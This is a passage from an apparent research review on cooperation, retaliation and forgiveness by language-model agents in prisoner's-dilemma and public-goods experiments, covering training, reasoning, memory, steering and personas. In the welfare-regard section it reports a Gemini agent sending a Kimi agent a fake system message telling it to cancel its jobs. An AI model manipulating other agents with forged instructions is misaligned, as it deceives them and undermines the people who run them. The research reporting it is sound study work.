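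In the reasoning they wrote before choosing, the models mostly considered their own payoffs and how likely the other player was to think as they did. They seldom mentioned the total benefit to both players. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, but together with the defections in the ordinary game, it suggests that these models cooperated for their own benefit. They weren't careful about the evidence, though, since Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores.

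#### Why a betrayal should weaken this motive

A betrayal is a round in which the players chose differently, so it is evidence against the correlation that made cooperation attractive. Suppose a player thinks there is an 80% chance that its opponent matches its moves 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that the opponent matches them half the time. It expects a match with probability 86%, so it cooperates. If the opponent betrays it in the first round, that probability falls to 63%, below the 71% threshold, so the player should now defect.

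A long run of matching moves would preserve the motive to cooperate. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, the same player would still expect a 91% chance of a match after a betrayal. It should therefore forgive late betrayals more readily than early ones, even in the last round, where a selfish player that ignores correlation would never forgive. It should also be more willing to cooperate after mutual defection than after a betrayal, because players who both defect have made the same choice.

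A betrayal weakens the argument even when the players are certain they share a strategy. Before the betrayal, both have seen the same history, so identical players make identical moves. Afterwards, their histories differ because one has exploited the other. Two tit-for-tat players would then make opposite moves, since each copies the other's last move.

Published data on forgiveness only partly fit these predictions. In Pal and colleagues' basic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated after a betrayal but always did after mutual defection, as the correlation account predicts. But in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated more often after a betrayal than after mutual defection, contrary to the predictions. Za and colleagues report marked differences in how forgiving models are but don't attribute them to expected correlation.

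Correlation also cannot explain why GPT-4o returned cooperation in the sequential game, because a second player that already knows the first player's move learns nothing about it from its own choice. The most likely explanations are guilt, a habit of returning cooperation, and copying the sample answer.

### Regard for another model's welfare

Direct evidence of concern would have to come from situations where the other side needs help, not just points. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven workplace-like settings with another AI agent. It looked for welfare regard, defined as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another possible subject of welfare for its own sake. Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent welfare regard in 38% of cases, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 showed it in 27% to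 32%.

The setting closest to a cooperation game involves a shared queue for computing jobs. One agent has just enough capacity to finish its work before a deadline. A second agent then arrives and can make no progress unless the first gives up some of its places in the queue. Grok gave up places most often, followed by GPT-5.5, yet these two models had the lowest averages across all the settings. Grok almost never comforted a subordinate agent that had received abusive comments, while Claude did so more than any other model. Comforting an agent and giving up resources for it are evidently different tendencies, and only the second resembles cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

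Cassel and colleagues examined Claude in more detail and found that it was far more likely to abandon its own work to help a stuck agent if that agent expressed strong distress. In another setting, Claude could step in when one agent was abusing another, but doing so left other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three conversations would go unreviewed, and did so less often as that number rose towards 200. This is how a player would behave if it weighed another's interests against a competing goal, rather than helping out of fixed habit.

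Claude's help also depended on how the prompt labelled the other agent, which has little to do with that agent's welfare. In a setting where agents compete for resources, Claude shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with a real Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Claude may simply favour its own model family, or it may expect an agent with its own name to reason as it does, which is the motive Za and colleagues identified. Their method of separating correlation from identity could help decide between these explanations.

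Cassel and colleagues caution that they measured only apparent regard for others. A model may share resources as a means to a larger goal, because its training to help users extends to other agents, or because it tends to avoid anything resembling harm. Their experiments can't distinguish these motives from real concern. Evidence from inside the models might do so better than more observations of behaviour.

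The experiments also don't show whether concern for another agent continues after that agent's betrayal. In most of the settings, the other agent had done nothing wrong. But in the queue setting, agents that had been refused places sometimes tried to trick the agents responding to their requests. One Gemini agent sent a Kimi agent a fake system message telling it to cancel its own jobs. The responding agents generally recognized such tricks. Comparing how many places they gave up before and after an attempted trick would test whether their concern continued.

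## What do training, reasoning and memory do to cooperation?

Neither self-interest nor concern for the other player accounts for all of the cooperation in these experiments. Some of it may be a habit that models learn in training. It may also depend on whether a model reasons before it moves, how much of the match it can see, and how the prompt describes the match. Some researchers have tested these causes by changing one and holding the rest fixed. Others have compared models that differ in many ways or looked for patterns in what a model computes, which can suggest a cause but can't establish it.

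### Training

Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This post-training rewards helpful and agreeable answers, so it might also make a model more inclined to cooperate. Affonso attributes the high cooperation rates of Anthropic's models to their training, though he acknowledges his data can't identify the cause.

Developers also differ in the text they train on and the size of their models, so comparing their models can't isolate the effect of post-training. Even small open models of similar size played very differently in *M-CARE* (2026). Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B each cooperated in every round of ten matches. In Llama 3.1 8B's matches, both players cooperated in only 52.8% of rounds, and one betrayed the other in 35.8%. The three models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to explain the difference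 in play.

A better test compares one model before and after post-training. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each family's base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and included the most recent rounds, up to a limit of either two or 40.

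These are the average cooperation rates with 40 rounds visible:

| Game | Base | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance game | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Contrary to the hypothesis, post-training lowered cooperation in every game except the traveler's dilemma, where post-trained models made higher, more cooperative claims. The drop was largest in the donation game, a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up some of their own payoff to benefit the other two. Post-trained models also cooperated less in the trust game.

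This comparison is close to an experiment, because the versions in a family share a starting point and the later ones differ from it mainly in their extra training. But the base models' 54% cooperation rate in the donation game may not reflect a choice to cooperate. It is close to the 50% expected from random choice, and it hardly changed as the total benefit of a donation fell from 2.4 times its cost to 1.1 times, so a base model that barely follows the rules could produce it. Base models weren't choosing at random in every game, since they cooperated 87% of the time in the assurance game, where joining a shared project pays off if enough others join. Still, part of the apparent drop in cooperation after training may reflect a better understanding of the game.

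The details of post-training also affect cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron-Cascade family through seven stages and found that late instruction-following training raised cooperation again. In one-shot public goods games, models with preference training contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than versions trained only on example answers. Over 200 rounds, the difference was −0.8 points and varied widely between model families.

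Affonso's explanation could still be right for Claude, because Anthropic may have trained it differently from these small models. Running the same comparison on Claude would require checkpoints that only Anthropic has. But the results do show that post-training doesn't generally make models more cooperative.

They also do not show whether training affects forgiveness, although Liu and colleagues may already have the data to answer that. In a separate test, they gave every version the same scripted histories and asked for one move. In one history, the model has cooperated in every round and its partners never have, so cooperating again would mean forgiving repeated betrayal. The published figures average the replies to this history with the replies to all the others.

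The same test also compared a prompt announcing the last round with one giving a 99% chance of another. In the public goods game, average contribution rates were almost the same, at 73.7% and 73.2%, even though contributing in a final round always loses points. In the common resource game, the chance of another round raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after training on example answers and 25 after preference or reward training. So post-training seems to have made models more responsive to the chance of another round only in the common resource game.

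### Reasoning before the move

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperate less than ordinary ones. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the seven. An agent therefore got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it put in.

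Each round, the agents also chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. Punishing someone cost 1 token and took 3 from the target. The prompt didn't state a goal. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
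| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The five OpenAI reasoning models in the bottom rows all contributed less on average than the four ordinary models. This correlation doesn't show that reasoning lowered contributions, because the models also differ in other ways. OpenAI changed more than reasoning between GPT-4o's training and o1-mini's, and Meta and DeepSeek made two of the four ordinary models.

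More reasoning didn't simply make o3-mini more selfish. Its rows are the only ones that compare one model with itself, and they show the opposite trend, since average contributions rose as reasoning effort increased. Contributions at high effort varied so much that the rise may be chance. At that setting, o3-mini earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 that agents would have earned by contributing nothing and punishing nobody. Given its contributions, it should have earned about 47.5 before punishment, so punishment probably destroyed about 10 tokens. Each punishment removes 4 tokens (1 from the punisher and 3 from the target), so that loss amounts to between two and three punishments per agent per round.

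The study can't show how any of these models respond to a past betrayal, because the agents' labels changed every round, so no agent could tell who had free-ridden before.

Switching reasoning on and off in a single model gives firmer evidence. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of four models play each other for 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked for a one-word answer in one condition, step-by-step reasoning in another, and optional private reasoning in a third. They report distances from the one-round equilibrium, which convert to these approximate cooperation rates if both copies cooperate equally often:

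| Model | One word | Step by step | Private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 15% | 67% |

The three larger models stopped cooperating constantly when asked to think step by step. Llama-3-70B then defected in almost every round. The two Qwen models defected in most rounds on average, but their play varied widely between runs. The prompt told the models to maximise their cumulative payoff over many rounds and did not specify a final round, yet Llama-3-70B's payoff fell from 3 points a round to about 1 when it reasoned. The increase in defection is therefore not evidence that reasoning made the models better at pursuing their own interests.

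The prompt also included a remark that both players defect in the Nash equilibrium. Removing it barely changed any model's one-word answers, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos didn't try this with step-by-step reasoning. A model that reasons has more opportunity to act on the remark, so the remark may have caused some of the defection.

*The Memory Curse*, which tested seven models with different amounts of visible history, also ran tests with reasoning switched off. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of rounds without reasoning and 6.9% with it. Those figures come from the game with the largest effect for that model, evidently the trust game. In the other three games, Llama cooperated in every round even with reasoning, so the effect depends heavily on the game.

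### What a reasoning model believes about its opponent

The extra defection may arise partly because reasoning leads a model to misjudge its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* examined this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, over 250 games of 30 rounds against five scripted opponents. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer what strategy its opponent was using and what it would play itself. They measured the probabilities of the possible answers instead of relying on the written text.

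The results imply these average probabilities of cooperating before any reasoning and after all of it:

| Opponent | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 73% | 17% |
| Tit-for-tat | 71% | 35% |
| Random | 68% | 13% |
| Always defect | 66% | 6% |

Before it reasoned, the model leaned towards cooperation almost regardless of its opponent. Reasoning moved it towards defection against all four opponents, which is the better choice against three of them but not against tit-for-tat. The first column may not reflect how a model without reasoning training would play, because reasoning models don't usually have to answer immediately.

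A mistaken belief about the opponent can keep a model from forgiving. In games against tit-for-tat, the prompt showed the previous ten rounds. As mutual defections filled that window, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. Between the first ten rounds and the final ten, the average probability it gave to tit-for-tat fell from 56% to 43%, and its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%.

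If the window contains only mutual defection, the model cannot tell tit-for-tat from constant defection, but it could still try cooperating. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, so continued mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. Cooperating once earns nothing in the current round, but against tit-for-tat it restores mutual cooperation from the next round, which is worth 0.7 × 3/(1 − 0.7) = 7 points. Against a constant defector, it loses 1 point compared with defecting. An optimiser should therefore cooperate if it gives tit-for-tat a probability above about 21%.

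The model's average of 43% is well above that, but it assigned tit-for-tat a high probability in some games and a probability near zero in others. Where the probability was near zero, refusing to forgive was consistent with maximising points given its false belief about the opponent. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds in which its final answer about the opponent's strategy was wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

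Within a trace, changes in the belief came before changes in the move more often than after them. This fits with the belief driving the move, but timing alone can't prove it. The researchers didn't replace the belief and check whether the move changed too.

They also used a method called the Jacobian lens to find words that the model was close to producing at each point in its reasoning. It often found words related to punishment and exploitation in rounds where the model never wrote them. In one round against tit-for-tat, the lens detected "exploit" 605 tokens before the model first wrote it. Fear of exploitation may therefore affect a model that doesn't mention it. However, exploitation words were more common against opponents that always cooperate than against those that always defect. An opponent that always cooperates can't exploit the model, so in those games the words were probably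 about the model exploiting its opponent.

### The memory curse

If old defections mislead a model about its partner, hiding them should increase cooperation. *The Memory Curse* varied the number of past rounds shown in the prompt from 0 to 80. Two or three copies of one model played for up to 500 rounds and were told that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew, the effect the paper is named after.

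These are the cooperation rates for two of the four games, by number of rounds visible:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, 0 | 2 | 80 | Public goods, 2 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.7% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 92.1% | 20.6% | 43.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.4% | 100% | 100% | 82.6% | 45.8% |
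| Mistral-7B | 81.7% | 96.9% | 85.3% | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 97.9% |

Some history helps cooperation, because a player with no memory can neither reward cooperation nor punish defection. Beyond a few rounds, more history often reduces cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game most relevant here, only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B cooperated less as the history grew. The other five models cooperated about 100% of the time at every history length from one round to 80. The 18 declines across the games vary greatly in size. One of them is Mistral's in the trust game, where its rate fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%.

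The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. One player defects, perhaps by chance, and the other retaliates. When the prompt shows only the last two rounds, both moves soon drop out of it and the players can return to cooperating. When it shows the last 80, the moves stay visible for 80 rounds, and players who see this record of conflict may defect again and add to it.

In the matches with 100% cooperation, almost no agents defected, so the loop never started. The researchers found that some highly cooperative models mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning, and concluded that these models notice past defections and override them. But a model that cooperated in every round had no past defections to override, so it must have been discussing defection as an option.

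#### Tests of the mechanism

Three interventions support the idea that the content of the history matters. In the first, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the length of the prompt can't be the main cause of the decline. But a false record of cooperation also gives a model a good reason to trust its partner, so the experiment can't show whether the models inferred something about the partner or just continued the pattern.

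In the second test, a copy of a model that saw two rounds of history played against a copy that saw 80. The shorter memory made Llama 4 Scout more forgiving but also easier to exploit. In the trust game, its long-memory copy cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its short-memory copy, so in at least 28% of rounds the short-memory copy cooperated and the long-memory copy did not.

The third test was more training. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on written reasoning from the public goods game, selecting passages that looked ahead to long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose in all four games:

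| Game | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% |

This is the clearest evidence that training can create a general tendency to cooperate, since three of the four games were new to the model. By contrast, when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, the training transferred poorly to other games.

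This result is weaker evidence that looking ahead caused the change. The researchers selected passages by their reasoning, not their final move, but 98% ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate. Training another copy on cooperative passages that don't look ahead would separate the two explanations. Testing the fine-tuned model against a constant defector would also help. The model should eventually stop cooperating if it learned to value the long run, but not if it learned always to cooperate.

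Liu and colleagues found that seeing more past rounds lowered cooperation more in tuned models than in base models. Averaged over six games, showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after training on example answers (instruction-tuning) and 11 after preference or reward training. Most of the increased sensitivity to history therefore came with instruction-tuning. Base models also responded less to payoffs, so this may again be partly because tuned models respond more to whatever the prompt contains.

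### A late push towards cooperation inside the model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked for the source of cooperation inside Llama-3-8B. The model processes its prompt in 32 layers. They used a method called the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next word. They applied it to prompts in which both players had been defecting for 5 to 24 rounds.

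The lens favoured "Defect" through layer 23 (counting from zero). The probability of "Cooperate" then climbed to 95% at layer 30 but fell to 39% at the last layer, so the model still leaned towards defection. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a "cooperative override". In Llama-3-70B, the probability of "Cooperate" had a similar peak but ended at 82%, and in Qwen2.5-72B it ended at 59%.

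The lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped early, so these swings needn't mean that it first chose one move and then another. An intervention gives better evidence. As the researchers strengthened one direction in the model's internal state at layer 22, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0% to 92.5%, and the text stayed fluent. The direction can therefore control the choice, but the method for finding it may not be reliable, because repeating the extraction on new prompts gave a nearly perpendicular direction with little effect.

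The paper also claims that the final probabilities match how cooperative the models are when they reason step by step, but its results contradict this. Llama-3-70B had the highest final probability of cooperating, at 82%, yet almost never cooperated when it reasoned. The paper describes the model's distance of zero from equilibrium as full cooperation, but a distance of zero means constant defection.

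The push towards cooperation doesn't come from post-training. It was stronger in the base version of Llama-3-8B, where it reached about 99% and didn't fall back at the end. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it agrees with the main result of Liu and colleagues. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos consider human writing mostly cooperative in tone and suggest that models learn the tendency from it, but they didn't test this.

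The override does not amount to forgiveness either. The three larger models cooperated with each other in every round. When they gave one-word answers against Llama-3-8B, which almost always defects, both sides were soon defecting. The published distances imply that the larger model cooperated in only two or three of the 50 rounds, stopping almost as soon as its partner betrayed it.

#### Steering with named features

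Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, steered models using features with recognisable meanings, taken from sparse autoencoders. These networks break a model's internal state into many components, each of which tends to respond to one concept.

An unsteered model, Mixtral 8x7B, first played 250 games against programs that defected at random. Mixtral defected more when its opponent did, but its play was too erratic to reflect a stable disposition. Against programs that never defected, it defected over 60% of the time in some games and almost never in others, with the same prompt.

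He did the steering on smaller models, without a live opponent. He showed Gemma-2B one of the 64 possible histories of a three-round game and measured the probability that it would defect in round 4. The average defection rate was 22% when he added a feature associated with sacrifice and 69% when he subtracted it. A feature for good-faith negotiation lowered defection by 28 percentage points.

Steering these features did change the moves, but the features' names may suggest more than the results support. Chojnacki screened 2,339 features, so some with fitting names could be among the most powerful by luck. The moves in his game were called "green" and "blue", and features for those words also shifted the choice strongly. He included them as a check, and they show that steering can change a move just by making one word more likely.

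His averages cover all 64 histories, including 16 in which the model cooperated in round 3 and the opponent defected. Reporting those 16 separately would show whether a feature like sacrifice makes a model more forgiving or just more cooperative in general.

### Personas

Changing the prompt is much easier than changing a model's internal state. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) tested GPT models with prompts describing altruistic, cooperative, selfish and competitive characters. The models cooperated most when given the altruistic and cooperative descriptions and least when given the selfish and competitive ones. With the altruistic description, the later model kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma even when its partner defected, but earlier models did not.

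When the prompt gave no character, the model played much as it did when given the cooperative character, so the researchers suggest that conditional reciprocity may be the default. They also argue that a model has no intrinsic behaviour, because the prompt selects one of the many characters the model can imitate. Later work suggests that different models respond differently to the same characters. If so, the claim about intrinsic behaviour goes too far.

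In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 characters with names and short life stories, such as one who forgives easily and another who retaliates if betrayed. Four small open models played each character for 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, with the usual payoffs and a short conversation before each move.

Phi4 and Ministral 3 cooperated throughout most sessions, whichever character they were given. Two Gemma models varied more. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently. Analytical ones were more likely to exploit the partner, but there were only two of them. Both players cooperated in about 74% of all rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. With so few betrayals, the experiment hardly tested whether the forgiving character forgives more than the vengeful one.

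Personas can therefore change how much a model cooperates, but some models keep to their default level of cooperation even when given a short life story. The evidence for a stable disposition is stronger for Phi4 and Ministral 3 than for the Gemma models, at least when the partner is friendly.

### Simpler explanations

An agent that seems disposed to cooperate could instead be reacting to familiar words, continuing a pattern, or failing to take in the rules.

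Some models cooperate less when the game's familiar words are replaced. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but changed "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square". The three larger models had cooperated in 100% of rounds with the original words. With the new labels, one of the two players cooperated on average in 52% of rounds for Llama-3-70B, 36% for Qwen2.5-32B and 47% for Qwen2.5-72B. In six randomly generated dilemmas with the same neutral labels, none of the three models cooperated more than 39% of the time.

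Naming the game can also change how often a model cooperates. Llama-3-8B cooperated in 2% of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt presented the same payoffs as an unnamed task, still with the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", it averaged 51%. After the researchers doubled every payoff and added 1, which leaves the incentives unchanged, it cooperated every time. Its defection apparently came from recognising the game rather than working out the payoffs.

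This is a serious problem for experiments that use the usual words, such as "cooperate", including most of those on reasoning and memory. It is less serious for Affonso's, where the models chose between arbitrary letters, so the word "cooperate" can't have triggered Claude's cooperation. Claude may still have recognised the payoffs, which are the most common in the literature.

The possibility that models are continuing the pattern in the history is harder to rule out. When the labels were neutral, the lens on Llama-3-8B showed a probability of 85% to 93% for whichever move the history repeated. The model may have been copying, but the repeated moves in those prompts were equilibrium moves, so repeating them was also a sensible reply.

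A model that copies the overall pattern of past moves would forgive a single betrayal after a long run of cooperation and keep defecting after a long conflict. The memory experiments fit this explanation as well as they fit a model that draws conclusions about its partner. The scripted histories that Liu and colleagues used could help separate the two. In one history, only the model has cooperated, so a model that copies its own past moves would cooperate and one that reciprocates would defect. In another, only its partners have cooperated, and the predictions are reversed.

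Finally, a model may fail to account for a rule that should change its play. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed, which makes sense because a player who won't meet the same partner again has less reason to build trust. Most of the models showed no comparable drop. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

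Cooperating as much with strangers as with a regular partner is hard to reconcile with payoff optimisation. The models could have a disposition to cooperate, or they might not have used the information about partners. Fontana and colleagues' comprehension questions, which most of their models answered fairly well, could help distinguish these explanations. If a model correctly answers questions about whether its partner changes every round and how that affects its own points, but still cooperates, that would be much stronger evidence of a disposition.

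## Does cooperation survive in groups and against exploiters?

When one of two players defects, the other knows who did it and can retaliate without hurting anyone else. In a group, retaliation is rarely that precise. If everyone pays into one pool, an agent that punishes a free rider by withholding its own contribution also lowers the payoffs of the players who did their share. Sometimes the agent can't tell who the free rider was, as in the public goods experiment on free-riding by reasoning models, where the agents' labels changed every round.

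Two-player games can also be harsher than most described so far, because the opponent may be designed or trained to test how far it can exploit the other player without retaliation.

### Paying for a free rider

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested five models in a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, then sees what everyone gave. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe wipes out what they have left with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 a round.

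Suppose one player never gives anything. The other five can still reach the target by giving 24 units each, which leaves each with 16. If they all give nothing, each expects to keep 40(1 − p). Covering for the free rider is better when 16 > 40(1 − p), or p > 0.6. Above that risk, a selfish player should keep giving even if it knows the free rider will never change, provided the other four also give. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperating with a constant defector always loses points.

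The models were Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In groups made up of copies of one model, all but Grok gave roughly 20 units each at every positive level of risk. All but GPT-5.6 Luna also gave when the risk, p, was zero, even though a contribution then only reduces the payoff of the player who makes it.

Much of the giving at zero risk seems to come from the lack of a stated individual goal. The main prompt said that the group "must" reach the target but gave each player no goal of their own. More neutral wording changed little. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4, though Grok still gave 36.7. They used only the main prompt in the tests with free-riding partners, so we don't know whether a selfish goal would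 have changed those results as much.

In these tests, each model played with five scripted partners of the same type. If the partners never give, the target is usually out of reach after round 6, because six players can add at most 96 units in the last four rounds. If the partners always give 4, they reach the target by themselves in round 6. Either way, the model would earn most by giving nothing, although it can't know that at the start. The table shows the average number of units it gave before and after the outcome was settled.

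| Model | Before, partners never give | Before, partners always give 4 | After, partners never give | After, partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

While the outcome was still undecided, only Claude gave less alongside free riders than alongside generous partners. The other four models gave more, which is the opposite of retaliation. Qwen gave about 3 units a round when nobody else was giving, compared with 2 when its partners were generous. It may have been trying to make up the shortfall, but it kept giving at the same rate after the target was out of reach and lost 30 of its 40 units. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of this late giving could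 be due to arithmetic errors.

The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* slightly overstates the result, because Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna practically stopped giving once it was pointless. Every model but Grok adapted to its partners but hardly at all to the level of risk. The type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in these models' contributions, while risk explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half the variation for a player that always chose the most profitable reply.

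Huynh and colleagues tested groups made up of copies of the same model, and asked the models in separate calls which of two plans earned more. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, yet they gave almost the same amount at low and high risk. Ignorance of the payoffs therefore doesn't fully explain why their giving barely changed.

#### Defecting when nobody can respond

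Qwen usually gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, when it was too late for anyone to retaliate or make up the difference. In groups of six Gemini players, each player gave almost exactly an equal share, and the groups never missed the target. When a Qwen player replaced one of the Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude players coped better with a Qwen player because they gave slightly more than they needed to.

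Self-interest is a poor explanation for Qwen's last move. A player that has given 18 units has 22 left. If it gives 2 more and the group succeeds, it keeps 20. If the group fails for lack of those 2 units, it expects 22(1 − p), where p is the risk of losing what it has left. That is more than 20 only if p is below 1/11, and the lowest risk in the mixed groups was 1/10. In groups of copies, Qwen skipped the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it seems to have responded to the round number rather than its own payoff.

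Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens if agents copy models that earn more. In a population of six, with everyone in one group, Qwen came to dominate because whoever gives least in a game always keeps most. At 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a randomly mixed population of 30, Gemini came to dominate at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight, so a test confined to one group can be misleading about which behaviour will spread.

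### One move for every neighbour

Retaliation can harm innocent players even without a shared pool. In the networked prisoner's dilemma in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, each agent makes one move per round against all its neighbours, so an agent that defects to punish one neighbour also defects against the others. If two neighbours cooperate, each gets 7 points. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. If both defect, both get 0.

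An agent may have four neighbours, three who cooperate and one who defects. If it defects to punish the defector, that neighbour loses 10 points, but the three cooperators lose 7 each, or 21 in total. The agent gains 9 points, so an observer can't tell whether it defected to punish or out of greed.

The researchers compared language models with people who had played this game on the same two networks. One was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each on average, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, players' neighbours changed at random every round. The table gives average cooperation rates, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

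| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The group averages are fairly close, and in both groups cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But some of this agreement comes from the choice of model. The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the lattice, got very different levels of cooperation, and chose Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human one.

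The agents were more alike than people were, especially on the lattice. When their neighbours kept changing, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less on both networks, while the agents cooperated 5 points less on the lattice but 5 points more on the uneven network.

Agents and people differ most in conditional cooperation, meaning how individual players respond to their neighbours' last moves. This is the evidence most relevant to betrayal. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, the cooperation rates of agents and people differed by an average of 39 percentage points among players who had just cooperated and 22 points among those who had just defected. After defecting themselves, agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people.

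These differences average over friendly and hostile neighbourhoods, so they don't isolate the response to betrayal. But agents and people differed most after they had just cooperated, which is the only time a neighbour could have betrayed them. Someone who saw only the group averages could easily conclude that Llama 4 responds to defectors much as people do.

### Anonymous partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied five agents that all ran on the same model. In each episode, every agent played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs against each of the others. Agents could see the moves in the current match and an anonymous record of earlier matches, but they never knew who their partner was. An agent could therefore retaliate against the right player during a match, but if it retaliated in a later match, it might punish the wrong one.

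Some societies contained two kinds of agent. Ordinary agents were given the rules and told to maximise their total score. Instructed agents were also told to treat occasional defections as mistakes, to retaliate only briefly, and not to defect just because the match was ending. Because these agents were instructed to forgive, their forgiveness is not evidence of the model's own disposition.

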